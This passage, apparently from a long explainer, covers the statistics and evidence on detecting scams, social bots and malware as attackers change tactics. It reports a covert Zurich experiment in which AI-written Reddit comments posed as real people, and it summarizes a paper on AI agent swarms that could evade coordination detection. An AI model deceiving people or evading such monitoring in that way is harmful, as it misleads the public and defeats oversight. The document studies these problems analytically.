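- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between ¾ and 1

If the shift is above the boundary, the best test's error probabilities approach zero as the sample grows. If it is below, any test's false-alarm and miss probabilities add up to nearly 1, so the test is little better than guessing. For a million texts, the formula gives a boundary of about 2.1 standard deviations if 100 are scams, and 3.1 if 10 are. These figures are only a guide, since the theorem describes what happens as the sample grows without limit.

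The likelihood-ratio test requires the values of β and r, but Donoho and Jin prove that a method called higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary without them. It counts the texts that score above each possible threshold, compares each count with the number expected from ordinary traffic, and takes the largest excess, measured in standard deviations.

In a later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) simulated a million scores, about 0.1% of them shifted by two standard deviations. Higher criticism clearly separated these samples from samples with no shift, even though a typical shifted score is far from the highest in the sample. About 22,750 ordinary scores should exceed 2, and the shifted scores add about 480, an excess of 3.2 standard deviations of the count. About 1,350 ordinary scores should exceed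 3, and the shifted scores add about 157, an excess of 4.3. The strongest evidence lies above the shifted scores' average of 2, because ordinary scores become rare faster than shifted ones as the threshold rises.

Searching every threshold makes false alarms more likely, because some threshold will usually show an excess by chance. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% therefore requires an excess of about 4 standard deviations instead of 2.33. Even then, the company could be sure that something was wrong without knowing which texts to block, because about nine in ten of the texts that score above 3 are ordinary.

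*Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extended the boundary to scores that don't follow a normal distribution. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) extended it to items with several measurements each, and Kotekal warns that reducing these to one score may discard relevant information. This is the main difficulty for the phone company. If its strangeness score reflects the signs of old scams, a new scam may not shift the score at all, and then no analysis of the scores can find it.

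Without a useful score, the company can only test whether the mix of texts has changed in any way. Suppose it sorts texts into k types and wants to detect any change of at least α in total variation distance. According to results reviewed in *Quantum Closeness Testing* (2019), this takes on the order of √k/α² texts. In the example of the scam that asks for a reply, the distance between scams and ordinary texts is 0.5, so a scam that makes up 1% of traffic changes the mix by 0.005. With a million types, √k/α² is 40 million, compared with 100,000 texts for a company that knew to count requests for a reply. The formula leaves out a constant factor. It also covers the worst case, so some changes would show up much sooner.

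### Alerts that are mostly false

Someone usually has to check an alert before the company acts on it. Suppose 0.1% of texts are scams, and the detector has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In 100,000 texts, it flags 50 of the 100 scams and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate texts. Its precision is

50/(50 + 999) = 4.8%

so only about one alert in 21 is real.

A new scam is hard to find among so many false alerts. Suppose that 10 of the 100 scams are of a new kind and that the detector flags two of them. A reviewer with time to read 100 of the 1,049 alerts has an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the two. A reviewer who does see one has little reason to think that a single odd text is the start of a campaign.

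The number of alerts is also a poor measure of whether the detector still works. If every scammer switched to a method that it missed completely, alerts would fall from 1,049 to 999. The count varies by about 32 in either direction by chance, so the company would probably not notice the drop. Precision would fall from 4.8% to zero, but even on a normal day, a reviewer who checked 50 alerts would have a 9% chance of finding no scams.

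A stricter threshold would improve precision. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the same recall, a third of alerts would be real. But recall usually falls when the threshold rises, and the first scams missed are those with middling scores, which are likely to include new scams that have only some of the familiar signs.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

The company learns that a text was a scam only if the detector flags it or a customer reports it. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Suppose scammers send 1,000 scams of a familiar kind and 1,000 of a new kind, with these results:

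| | Caught | Reported by customers | Never discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scams | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| New scams | 20 | 30 | 950 |
| Total | 970 | 80 | 950 |

The company knows of 1,050 scams and caught 970 of them, so its measured recall is 92.4%. There were 2,000 scams in total, so its true recall is 48.5%. Both figures were 95% before the new scam appeared, so true recall has almost halved while measured recall has fallen by less than three percentage points.

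If the company measured recall separately for each kind of scam, it would see that it had caught only 20 of the 50 new scams it knew about. That recall of 40% is still far above the true 2%, but it is low enough to cause concern. But to measure this, someone would first have to notice that those 50 texts were the same kind of scam.

Retraining on these records can leave the detector still missing the new scams. Suppose the company treats every text that nobody flagged or reported as legitimate. Of the 1,000 new scams, 50 then enter the training data labeled as scams and 950 labeled as legitimate. If they all look alike to the detector, a model that fits the labels as well as possible will give each of them a scam probability of 5%, even if no honest text resembles them. It will pass all 1,000, including the 20 that the old detector caught.

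The held-out test has the same wrong labels, so it counts most of these misses as correct answers. A better detector that caught all 2,000 scams would appear to have flagged 950 legitimate texts. Leaving aside other false alarms, its measured precision would be 52.5%, compared with 100% for the old detector, and the company might well reject it.

The company can avoid some of this by training only on texts that someone has checked. Fifty confirmed examples may be enough to start with, since Mixtral's recall on recent spam rose by more than 11 points with just five. But these 50 are not typical of the new scams. The detector caught 20 because they resembled old scams, and customers reported the other 30 because they realised something was wrong. The most convincing scams are the least likely to reach the training data unless staff also read texts chosen at random.

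Labelling is expensive, so some researchers try to detect changes without labels. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for computer networks that periodically groups recent traffic by the features inside an existing detector, and retrains the detector if too much of the traffic looks unusual. The system doesn't depend on reports, but it can only detect a new attack that looks unusual to the old detector. Retraining on recent traffic can also make the detector stop recognising older attacks that may return, a problem Zha and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting.

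### Reports arrive late

The company knows immediately which scams it caught, but may not hear about the others for weeks. Suppose all 80 reports of missed scams in the example take four weeks to arrive. At first the company knows only about the 970 scams it caught, so its measured recall is 100%. Four weeks later, the figure falls to 92.4%. The newest measurement overstates recall the most, and it's the one the company would rely on to notice a new problem.

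The delay matters more if the manipulation is growing. Suppose the total number of new scams sent doubles every week, and reports arrive four weeks after the scams are sent. By the time the company receives its first 30 reports, which concern the first 1,000 scams, the total has reached 16,000. With a two-week delay, it would be 4,000. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CuSum for such cases, in which each additional step of delay multiplies the penalty instead of adding a fixed amount.

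### Manipulators who respond

The discussion so far has assumed that the scam stays the same while the company tries to find it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) instead models spam filtering as a game in which the spammer changes messages to get past the filter. The model assigns a cost to each change and a fixed value to getting a message through. The spammer makes the lowest-cost change that gets the message past the filter, or leaves the message alone if that cost exceeds the value of getting it through.

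Researchers simulated a spammer adapting to a standard filter, using emails that included 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of them before the spammer adapted and between 408 and all 481 afterward, depending on which kinds of change the researchers allowed. It blocked two legitimate messages both times, so complaints about blocked mail would have given no warning.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipates the spammer's best response. It missed between 93 and 164 spam messages and blocked at most one legitimate message, so planning for an opponent can recover most of the lost performance. However, the filter was given a full list of the changes the spammer could make and how much each one counted against the spammer, which a company facing a new manipulation doesn't have. When the researchers repeated one version of the game for many rounds, the two sides never settled,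 and the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

Many companies respond to change by retraining when performance drops, but each update gives manipulators a reason to change tactics again. Dalvi and colleagues argue that methods designed for concept drift aren't enough here, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why waiting for a measured change works particularly badly for attack detection. Attackers adopt new tools as soon as they become available, they change their tactics because defenders are tracking them, and legitimate behaviour keeps changing. The paper adds that updates triggered by falling accuracy are no more reliable than the detector whose accuracy is being measured. In the selective-labels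 example, a rule to retrain whenever measured recall fell below 90% would never have triggered retraining.

A detector can be out of date much more of the time if scammers respond to its updates. Suppose the company takes 21 days to notice a new scam, collect examples and update its detector. If scammers change methods every 60 days regardless of what the company does, the detector is out of date 35% of the time. If they change methods seven days after each update, a full cycle lasts 28 days and the detector is out of date for 21 of them, or 75% of the time. Cutting the company's 21 days to seven would reduce this to 50%, but faster updates can't eliminate the gap as long as scammers keep responding to them.

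Manipulators can't change everything. A spam message still has to sell the product, and a network attack still has to reach its target. Michel and colleagues therefore choose in advance features that have stayed stable over time, including patterns of which machines connect to each other. In one test, their measure of retained performance ended at 0.60 with these features and 0.38 with standard ones. This approach slows the decline, but it relies on new attacks leaving the same traces as old ones.

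### When is early discovery likely?

People can sometimes notice a new manipulation before it spreads. In the selective-labels example, customers reported 30 of the 1,000 new scams. At that rate, if reports arrived promptly, there would be a 95% chance of at least one report among the first 100 scams. The statistical test needed 1,000 scams, even when the pattern to look for was specified in advance. But someone has to read that one report and recognise its importance, which is harder because customers also report plenty of honest marketing.

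Early discovery is most likely when victims quickly realise that they have been harmed and know where to report it. Somebody whose bank account has been emptied will probably call the bank, but a shopper who buys a poor product because of fake reviews may never learn that the reviews were fake. It also helps if the truth is easy to check, or if the scammer sends identical messages, because the company can then use one confirmed report to find all the other copies.

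Large companies can find a new scam sooner than small ones, but no fewer copies get through first. A company that carries 100 million texts a day receives 10 million in less than two and a half hours. If it knew what to look for, it could find the scam at 0.1% prevalence on the first morning, but about 10,000 copies would already have arrived.

We can't tell from known cases how often manipulation is found late, because they leave out any manipulation that nobody found. They may also leave out cases that were stopped early, since researchers rarely write about a scam that a filter blocks after ten messages. Suppose there are 100 new manipulations. Companies stop 40 early, and researchers write about five of them. Companies find another 30 after they have spread, and researchers write about 25 of those. Nobody finds the remaining 30. In the published record, 25 of 30 cases, or 83%, were found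 late, while the true share that spread unnoticed is 60%. If companies had instead stopped only ten early and never found 60, with the same 30 cases published, the true share would be 90%, and the published figure would be too low.

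## What happened when bot detectors met new kinds of bots?

Social media bots are accounts controlled at least partly by software. Some harmlessly post computer-generated art, but others send spam, inflate somebody's popularity or pose as ordinary voters. Researchers have published bot detectors since about 2009, and bots have changed a good deal in that time. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known test of older detectors on newer bots.

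### Three groups of accounts on Twitter

Cresci and colleagues found the first group during the 2014 election for mayor of Rome. A marketing firm working for one of the runners-up ran almost 1,000 automated accounts. Each had a full profile and thousands of followers, and posted a few ordinary tweets a day, such as quotations and songs. But whenever the candidate posted a tweet, all of them retweeted it within minutes. Dozens of real people tried to start conversations with the accounts.

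The second group spent months promoting Talnts, an app for hiring artists, and the third advertised products on Amazon. Both mixed their advertising with harmless tweets.

To check which accounts were bots, the researchers compared every suspect with all the others and looked for shared behaviour. They certified 991 accounts in the Rome group as bots, about half of all the accounts that had retweeted the candidate. They also certified 3,457 app promoters (94.5% of suspects) and 464 Amazon spammers (89.3%). For comparison, they collected several groups of traditional bots, whose designs researchers already knew, and 3,474 genuine accounts, whose owners had replied to a simple question.

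Labelling accounts by comparing them with one another can expose bots that look normal individually. But the method would have missed any bot that behaved differently from the rest of its group, so every account it labelled a bot resembled others. This matters when interpreting the results of detectors that also look for similar accounts.

### Suspensions and human judgement

Cresci and colleagues waited several years, then checked which accounts Twitter had suspended. Twitter had suspended 99 of 100 traditional bots that sent scam links and promised prize money, and 73.5% of 3,351 fake followers that the researchers had bought online. It had suspended only 4.6% of the Rome accounts, 3.8% of the app promoters and none of the Amazon spammers.

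The age of the accounts doesn't explain the contrast, because the accounts that sent scam links were younger than most of the new bots. Some traditional bots also survived. Twitter had suspended only 8.6% of another group, 1,000 spammers from about 2009. But an account that is still active doesn't prove that Twitter failed to detect it. Twitter suspends accounts for breaking its rules, and sending scam links is a much clearer offence than retweeting a politician, so staff may have noticed the Rome accounts and decided not to suspend them.

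The researchers then paid 247 Twitter users from 42 countries to classify accounts, with at least three people judging each one. The majority correctly classified 91% of the traditional bots and 92% of the genuine accounts, but only 24% of the 1,393 new bots, mistaking the rest for people.

The study's design probably exaggerated this gap. To take part, people had to get at least 70% of the test questions right, which included traditional bots but no new ones. The traditional bots in the main task were also easy to spot, since they tweeted job offers over and over. Still, people who had shown some skill at spotting bots missed three quarters of the new ones. They caught 8% of the Rome accounts and 51% of the Amazon spammers.

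### Old detectors and new bots

Cresci and colleagues built two test sets for the detectors, one with the Rome accounts and one with the Amazon spammers, and added genuine accounts to each. One detector was BotOrNot?, a public service from Indiana University later renamed Botometer. It used more than 1,000 features of an account and had been trained on about 15,000 bot accounts and 15,000 human accounts. Another was a published classifier that relied on an account's relationships, timing and signs of automation. The researchers rebuilt it and trained it on its original data, which included the 1,000 spammers from about 2009.

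| Method | Recall, Rome accounts | Recall, Amazon spammers |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human judges | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| BotOrNot? | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Classifier trained on older spammers | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Clustering, mostly by text | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Clustering by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Digital DNA | 0.97 | 0.86 |

BotOrNot? missed about four in five of the Rome accounts but caught nearly all the Amazon spammers, so a new group of bots won't necessarily get past an old detector. The figure of 0.95 needs some caution, however. BotOrNot? reportedly classified 98.1% of the genuine accounts in the second set correctly and had an overall accuracy of 92.2%. Accuracy is a weighted average of the shares of bots and genuine accounts classified correctly, so it can't be lower than both, and at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

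The last two methods in the table need no labelled examples. They compare accounts with one another and look for groups that are too similar. The first measures how alike accounts are in their links, hashtags, mentions and retweets, connects similar accounts in a graph, and searches the graph for clusters. With its original search algorithm, the method put every account into a single cluster. Cresci and colleagues replaced that algorithm to get the results in the table, so those results don't show how well the unmodified method would have worked.

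Digital DNA, which members of the same team had developed, turns each account's history into a string of letters. For example, one letter could stand for an original tweet, another for a reply and a third for a retweet. It then finds the longest run of letters that all the accounts in a group share. As the group grows, this run gets shorter quickly among genuine accounts but stays long among bots that follow the same routine.

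Comparing accounts isn't enough by itself. The text-based method also clusters unlabelled accounts, but 95 of its 126 features describe the text of tweets. The new bots mostly posted ordinary text, so the method caught only about a third of them.

### Why a group has to be large

Cresci and colleagues argue that a large enough group of bots will always leave traces of automation, however sophisticated each bot is, because the bots share a goal. A keen supporter might retweet a politician within minutes, but it is hard to explain a thousand accounts doing so every time unless someone is coordinating them.

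A simplified calculation shows why the size of a matching group matters. Suppose an analyst records the last 20 actions of a million genuine accounts, and that people choose at random between tweeting, replying and retweeting. Any two accounts have the same string with probability (1/3)^20, or about one in 3.5 billion. But a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so around 140 pairs match by chance, and a matching pair is very weak evidence. A matching trio is much stronger evidence, because the expected number of trios that match by chance is only about 0.014.

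Real people are more repetitive than this. Suppose 80% of everyone's actions are retweets. The chance of 20 retweets in a row is then 0.8^20, or about 1.15%, so about 11,500 of the million genuine accounts would have that string, with a standard deviation of about 107. Adding 50 bots that only retweet would raise the count by less than half a standard deviation, too little to distinguish from chance, but adding 1,000 would raise it by more than nine.

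Even then, the excess doesn't show which accounts are bots, and some real methods have the same limitation. Cresci and colleagues describe one that compares a group's join dates and follower counts with those of an untampered group. It can reveal that somebody has manipulated a restaurant's reviews, for example, but another method has to find the accounts responsible.

The rarer the behavior a group of accounts shares, the smaller the group can be and still stand out. Few genuine accounts always retweet the same politician within minutes, so the Rome accounts would have stood out in smaller numbers than accounts that just retweeted a lot.

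### The earthquake question

Cresci and colleagues published their collection of accounts, which became one of the most widely used datasets for training and testing bot detectors. A neural network later achieved almost perfect results on it. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that asking only whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" worked nearly as well, with an accuracy of 0.98.

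The genuine accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who had tweeted about an earthquake and asked them for details. Nearly all the humans in the collection had therefore used the word, while the bots were unlikely to. A detector that relies on this shortcut will get excellent scores without learning anything useful about bots.

Other collections had similar problems. In one from 2011, asking at most two questions about each account gave an accuracy of 0.91, and an important question was when the account was created. BotOrNot? was trained on a version of this collection, which may help explain why it did so badly in Rome.

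Hays and colleagues also tested whether classifiers could transfer between collections. For each of ten collections, they trained a classifier on the others and tested it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of bots and humans classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Seven of the ten classifiers scored between 0.52 and 0.62. The other three scored between 0.77 and 0.84, but their test collections shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. The classifiers used only a few basic counts, such as followers and tweets, so detectors with richer information might transfer better.

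Botometer's developers had already had some success with this. In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020) observed that human accounts look fairly similar from one collection to another, while each kind of bot has different distinguishing features. So they trained a separate classifier for each kind, such as spammers and fake followers, and used whichever gave the most decisive answer. Across six test collections, average recall rose from 42% to 84% and precision from 52% to 64%, although two of the six contained some bots from the training data.

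Hays and colleagues are doubtful about dividing bots into types this way. They found that a simple set of rules could identify which of seven collections a spam bot came from with 0.97 accuracy. A classifier for spam bots might therefore learn the quirks of those collections instead of what spam bots have in common. The improvement in recall holds for the collections tested, but it may not carry over to spam bots gathered in other ways.

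*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) argues that studies relying on Botometer have mostly counted misclassified people, and that nobody has produced a credible example of a malicious social bot. The second claim seems too strong. Almost 1,000 accounts retweeting one candidate within minutes are good evidence of automation, even though outsiders can't see the software. But the paper is right that a high score from a detector doesn't prove that an account is a bot.

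The main result about the older detectors holds despite the earthquake problem. BotOrNot? and the classifier trained on older spammers had both learned from other data, so they couldn't have picked up the earthquake shortcut. Their recall also depends only on the bots in the test, not on where the genuine accounts came from. Both missed roughly four in five of the Rome accounts, which is still good evidence that a trained detector can fail on a new kind of bot.

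The success of the group methods is less certain. They look for similar accounts, and similarity had helped determine the test's labels. The test also left out the genuine accounts that are hardest to tell from bots. About half the accounts that retweeted the Roman candidate weren't certified as bots, and many presumably belonged to real supporters. The test instead used the accounts of people who had tweeted about earthquakes, so it doesn't measure how often a group method would mistake enthusiastic supporters for bots.

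### Bots driven by language models

A language model can write a different message for every account and reply to what people say, which makes bots harder to recognise from their text. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares its own detector with 11 others on two collections of such bots. Fox8-23 contains 1,140 bots from Twitter, and BotSim-24 contains 1,906 from a simulated social network.

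Accuracy varied widely between detectors. A detector based on digital DNA was 82% accurate on the Twitter bots but only 53% accurate on the simulated ones. UnDBot, which looks for communities of bots without using labels, had a recall above 99% on both collections, but only because it flagged nearly every account, and its accuracy was 52% and 50%. TRACE-Bot, which combines profile information, patterns of activity and signs of machine-written text, had an accuracy of 98.5% and 97.5%. CACL, an existing detector, was almost as accurate, at 98.0% and 97.0%.

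So current methods can separate the bots in these collections from the people. But Wang and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test accounts, so their scores don't measure how well the detector would do on a new kind of bot.

One of their own experiments is a reason for caution. With only profile information, such as an account's creation date, follower count and settings, TRACE-Bot scored 98.5% on the Twitter bots, the same as the full system, and 99.0% on the simulated bots, better than the full system. With only the tweets, it scored 82% and 80%, respectively.

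Profiles may really be that informative. But the genuine accounts in Fox8-23 came from several older collections, including ones from 2017, 2018 and 2019, while the bots came from a collection published in 2023. A detector might be able to separate them largely by account age, much as the earthquake question separated the accounts in the earlier collection. Training on one collection and testing on the other would help show whether this is happening.

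*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) makes a better case for looking beyond the text. On 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts, features of an account's history worked about as well alone as when combined with features of its content. They still worked after the researchers rewrote the bots' tweets to match the surface statistics of human ones, which makes sense because rewriting a tweet is easy and doesn't change the account's past. But an account's recorded history can reflect how researchers chose the account, and a hijacked account has a genuine history, as in the phone company scam about an urgent bill.

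*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that random sampling makes standard benchmarks overstate performance, and recommends harder tests. Researchers could train a detector on past elections and test it on current discussions, or train it on X and test it on Mastodon, a smaller social network. The paper also recommends including genuine users who post as often as bots but don't coordinate with anyone. Such tests would make it harder for a detector to succeed just by recognising where the data came from.

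### An experiment that Reddit users didn't know about

In November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. They didn't tell the users, the moderators or Reddit. People on the forum describe an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

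*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that the accounts commented on 1,061 posts over four months. Comments tailored to the poster's inferred age, gender, politics and other characteristics earned a delta 18% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 25%. Comments written without this information earned one 17% of the time. Comments from a model trained on the forum's previously successful comments earned one 9% of the time, and the human baseline was 3%.

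These figures are less reliable than they appear. The researchers left out posts that had since been deleted, which removed 55% of the posts and left a sample of 478. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, also criticise the study for not controlling for trolls or other bots. Some of the accounts awarding deltas may have been bots. A delta also records only what someone posted at the time, so it can't show whether their change of opinion lasted.

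The team reports that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, though some may have suspected it without saying so. The experiment came to light because the researchers disclosed it. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the comments, they contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told the community on April 26.

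Many people were angry, particularly because some accounts had posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes an information scientist who called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study as important. They later decided not to publish the results.

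It's harder to say how well Reddit's own detection worked. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that, according to Reddit's chief legal officer, neither the company nor the moderators had known about the experiment beforehand. He also said that Reddit had detected many of the fake accounts. Both statements could be true, since Reddit could have removed accounts as ordinary fakes without realising that they belonged together. Alpert and Adams put the number detected at 21 of the 34 accounts that the researchers disclosed, but note that the order of events is unclear. Without the dates of detection, 21 out of 34 can't be treated as a measure of recall during the experiment.

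Group comparison would have been difficult here too, because there were only 34 accounts in a very large community and each comment answered a particular post. An analyst would have needed to find some rare trait that the accounts shared.

### Could coordinated AI accounts avoid group detection?

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that much larger groups could also become hard to detect. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

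Group detection looks for accounts so similar that they are unlikely to be independent. Older bots often copied one another's text or posted at the same moment, but AI agents could behave more like separate people. In the retweet example, 1,000 bots with the same pattern were easy to notice. If only 100 of them showed the pattern at any one time, the excess would be less than one standard deviation.

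Schroeder and colleagues haven't measured how well a real swarm avoids detection, and they call their predictions about harm to democracy "conditional claims". They disagree with Cresci and colleagues about how much evidence a shared goal must leave behind. If 1,000 accounts support the same candidate, some statistical connection between them will probably remain. But real campaigners also share a goal and often act in bursts, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell a swarm from real campaigners. They still recommend continuous monitoring for unusual coordination, with public audits, because it would make manipulation more expensive even if some of it got through. They also want stronger proof that accounts belong to real people, with protection for those who need to remain anonymous.

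An operation that avoids detection may still fail to change anyone's mind. Schroeder and colleagues cite research by Eady and colleagues (2023) on the Twitter operation that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that cost and speed limited the human operators, and that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, which these measures might not capture.

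That reply is reasonable, but it explains why a swarm might do better without showing that it would. The Reddit experiment offers some support because its comments persuaded people to award deltas. However, those people had asked for counterarguments, so they are a poor guide to how voters scrolling past political posts would react. The Russian result doesn't rule out an effect too small for the study to detect, and it concerns a campaign that people ran without today's language models. Still, it is a reason not to infer political influence from the number of bots or from how many a detector misses. The candidate in Rome had a thousand accounts and lost, although nobody knows how he would have done without them.

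## How much accuracy do detectors lose on later cases in other fields?

Malware researchers have better records than bot researchers. Public archives hold millions of dated apps and files, and a service called VirusTotal scans them with about 70 antivirus products. Android researchers usually label an app as malware if at least four products flag it and as harmless if none do, and discard the rest. They can therefore train a detector on one year's apps and test it on the next year's, though for a long time few did.

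### Training on the future

The usual test was 10-fold cross-validation. Researchers shuffle all their apps, divide them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. As with the phone company's random split, the detector can then train on newer apps than those it is tested on. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs, and shuffling puts members of nearly every family in the training data. When the detector is tested on a family that first appeared in 2016, it has usually trained on other members of that family, which a detector in use in 2015 couldn't have done.

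*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) proposed three rules for a realistic test. Every training app must be older than every test app. The malware and the harmless apps in a test must come from the same period, or a detector can tell them apart by the version of Android they were written for. The share of malware in the test must match the real share, which the paper puts at about 10% for Android.

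They applied the rules to 129,728 apps, training on 2014 and testing on 2015 and 2016. Their main measure was the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which is high only when precision and recall are both high. Drebin, a detector that looks for features such as the permissions an app requests, scored 0.91 in cross-validation and 0.58 in the realistic test. MaMaDroid, which looks at which functions in an app call which others, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. The extended *TESSERACT* (2024) repeated the experiment with apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin fell from 0.85 to 0.47, and a neural network using the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

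The rule about the share of malware matters because a test with too much malware can hide a detector's decline. When malware made up 90% of both the training and the test apps, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 in cross-validation and 0.96 on later apps. But a detector that called every app malware would have scored 0.95 in that test, because its precision would be 90% and its recall 100%.

An analyst who checked only the detectors' alerts might not have noticed the decline. Over the two test years, Drebin's precision averaged 0.75 and its recall 0.48, so about three in four of its alerts were correct, but it missed more than half the malware. MaMaDroid had a similar precision, 0.77, and a recall of only 0.20.

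### Fewer false alarms, more missed malware

A longer record shows the same pattern more clearly. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a test on familiar data. These are the results for LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees:

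| Test apps | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Complaints about blocked apps would have become rarer as the detector got worse. However, its scores partly recovered for apps from 2019 to 2022 before falling again between 2023 and 2024, so these figures don't give a yearly rate of loss. In practice, few companies would leave a detector unchanged for a decade.

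Giving the detector more kinds of information may help. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) combined features of an app's code with a record of what it did in a sandbox (an isolated computer for running suspect programs safely) and a map of its function calls. On the most distant test period, LightGBM's F1 score was 36% with code features alone and 48% with the best combination. Both had been about 92% on familiar apps. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, since the researchers picked the best combination separately for each test.

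### Files that every product missed

A detector may lose very little accuracy over a few weeks. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on 2.6 million files, mostly Windows programs, from 52 weeks and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 94.5% of the malware, and its AUROC was 0.997.

They also assembled 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal had flagged at first. At least five products flagged each of them in a new scan 30 or more days later. The new classifier also did worse on these files, with an AUROC of 0.954. It ranked a harmless file above a malicious one in 4.6% of pairs, compared with 0.3% in the ordinary test. The files' age can't explain the difference, because they came from all 64 weeks, including the year of the training data.

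Joyce and colleagues put more weight on another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 0.997 to 0.57. That exaggerates the drop, because malware made up half of the ordinary test but only about 2% of this one, which by itself lowers precision. A fairer comparison is with 2,709 files from 75 malware families absent from training, which the researchers tested against the same harmless files. Malware was even rarer in that test, yet the score was 0.90. Files that had already evaded existing products were therefore harder to detect than files that merely belonged to new families.

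Even this collection leaves out the worst cases, because a file that no product had flagged by the later scan counts as harmless.

### When confidence stops being a warning

Most of these studies measure how much accuracy falls, but not whether the detectors fail silently. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested whether Android malware detectors give low confidence to their wrong predictions. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and ran them month by month until the end of 2024, retraining them each month on 400 newly labelled apps, generally those with the least certain predictions.

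They compared sixteen combinations of a detector and a confidence score. On average, 400 apps were about 11.7% of a month's total, so an analyst who checked 400 at random would have found about that share of the errors. An analyst who checked the 400 least confident predictions would have found between 17.2% and 30.6%, depending on the combination. Confidence scores therefore helped, but the analyst would still have missed at least two thirds of the errors.

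Some detectors were wrong most often when they were most confident. CADE, which measures how far an app lies from familiar examples, had an error rate of 16.8% on its most confident 1% of predictions, about twice the typical rate overall. For nine of the sixteen combinations, holding back uncertain predictions lowered the F1 score of the remaining predictions, because it removed correct malware detections faster than it removed errors.

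A detector's confidence can become less reliable even as its predictions improve. On an older collection of apps, one neural network's F1 score rose by an average of 1.8 percentage points a month, while the AUROC of its confidence for separating wrong predictions from right ones fell from 0.76 to 0.46, which is no better than chance. An operator who saw only the improving F1 score would have had no reason to distrust the confident answers.

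Operators can also look for changes in the data or in a retrained detector's rules. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) compared several such indicators with later falls in accuracy across six malware families and found that none was best in every case.

### How far retraining helps

Retraining restored much of the lost performance in Pendlebury and colleagues' experiment. When they labelled every new app and retrained monthly, Drebin's average F1 score over the two years rose from 0.58 to 0.82, but this required about 72,000 labels. Labelling only the 1% of apps whose classification was least certain, about 30 a month, raised the score to 0.71, more than half of the full gain.

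Herzog and colleagues got a less encouraging result. Despite monthly retraining on 400 labels, every detector's F1 score declined over the 30 test months, by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month. The best detector averaged only 43.5%. But when they ran five of the methods on three older collections, F1 mostly stayed level on two and rose on the third. A researcher who used only the older collections might have concluded that retraining solved the problem.

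Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, kept performance steady without retraining. They trained on Windows programs from September 2019 and tested on programs from the following twelve months. A conventional classifier, which used features such as file size and byte counts, fell from an F1 score of 0.975 to 0.91. In the last month, it missed 27% of malware from families absent from training and 15% from families it had trained on. Changed malware from known families was still the bigger problem, accounting for about three quarters of the misses, because those families were much more common.

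The researchers then gave Gemini, Google's language model, sandbox reports on the September malware and had it write rules describing suspicious behaviour, such as a particular way of hiding files. They kept a rule only if it flagged none of 7,006 harmless programs. Their system, Trident, takes a majority vote among the conventional classifier, these rules and Gemini's classification of the report. Its F1 score was 0.975 at both the beginning and the end of the year. The reasoning is that a criminal can change a file's size by accident, but needs a new idea to change how the program attacks a computer.

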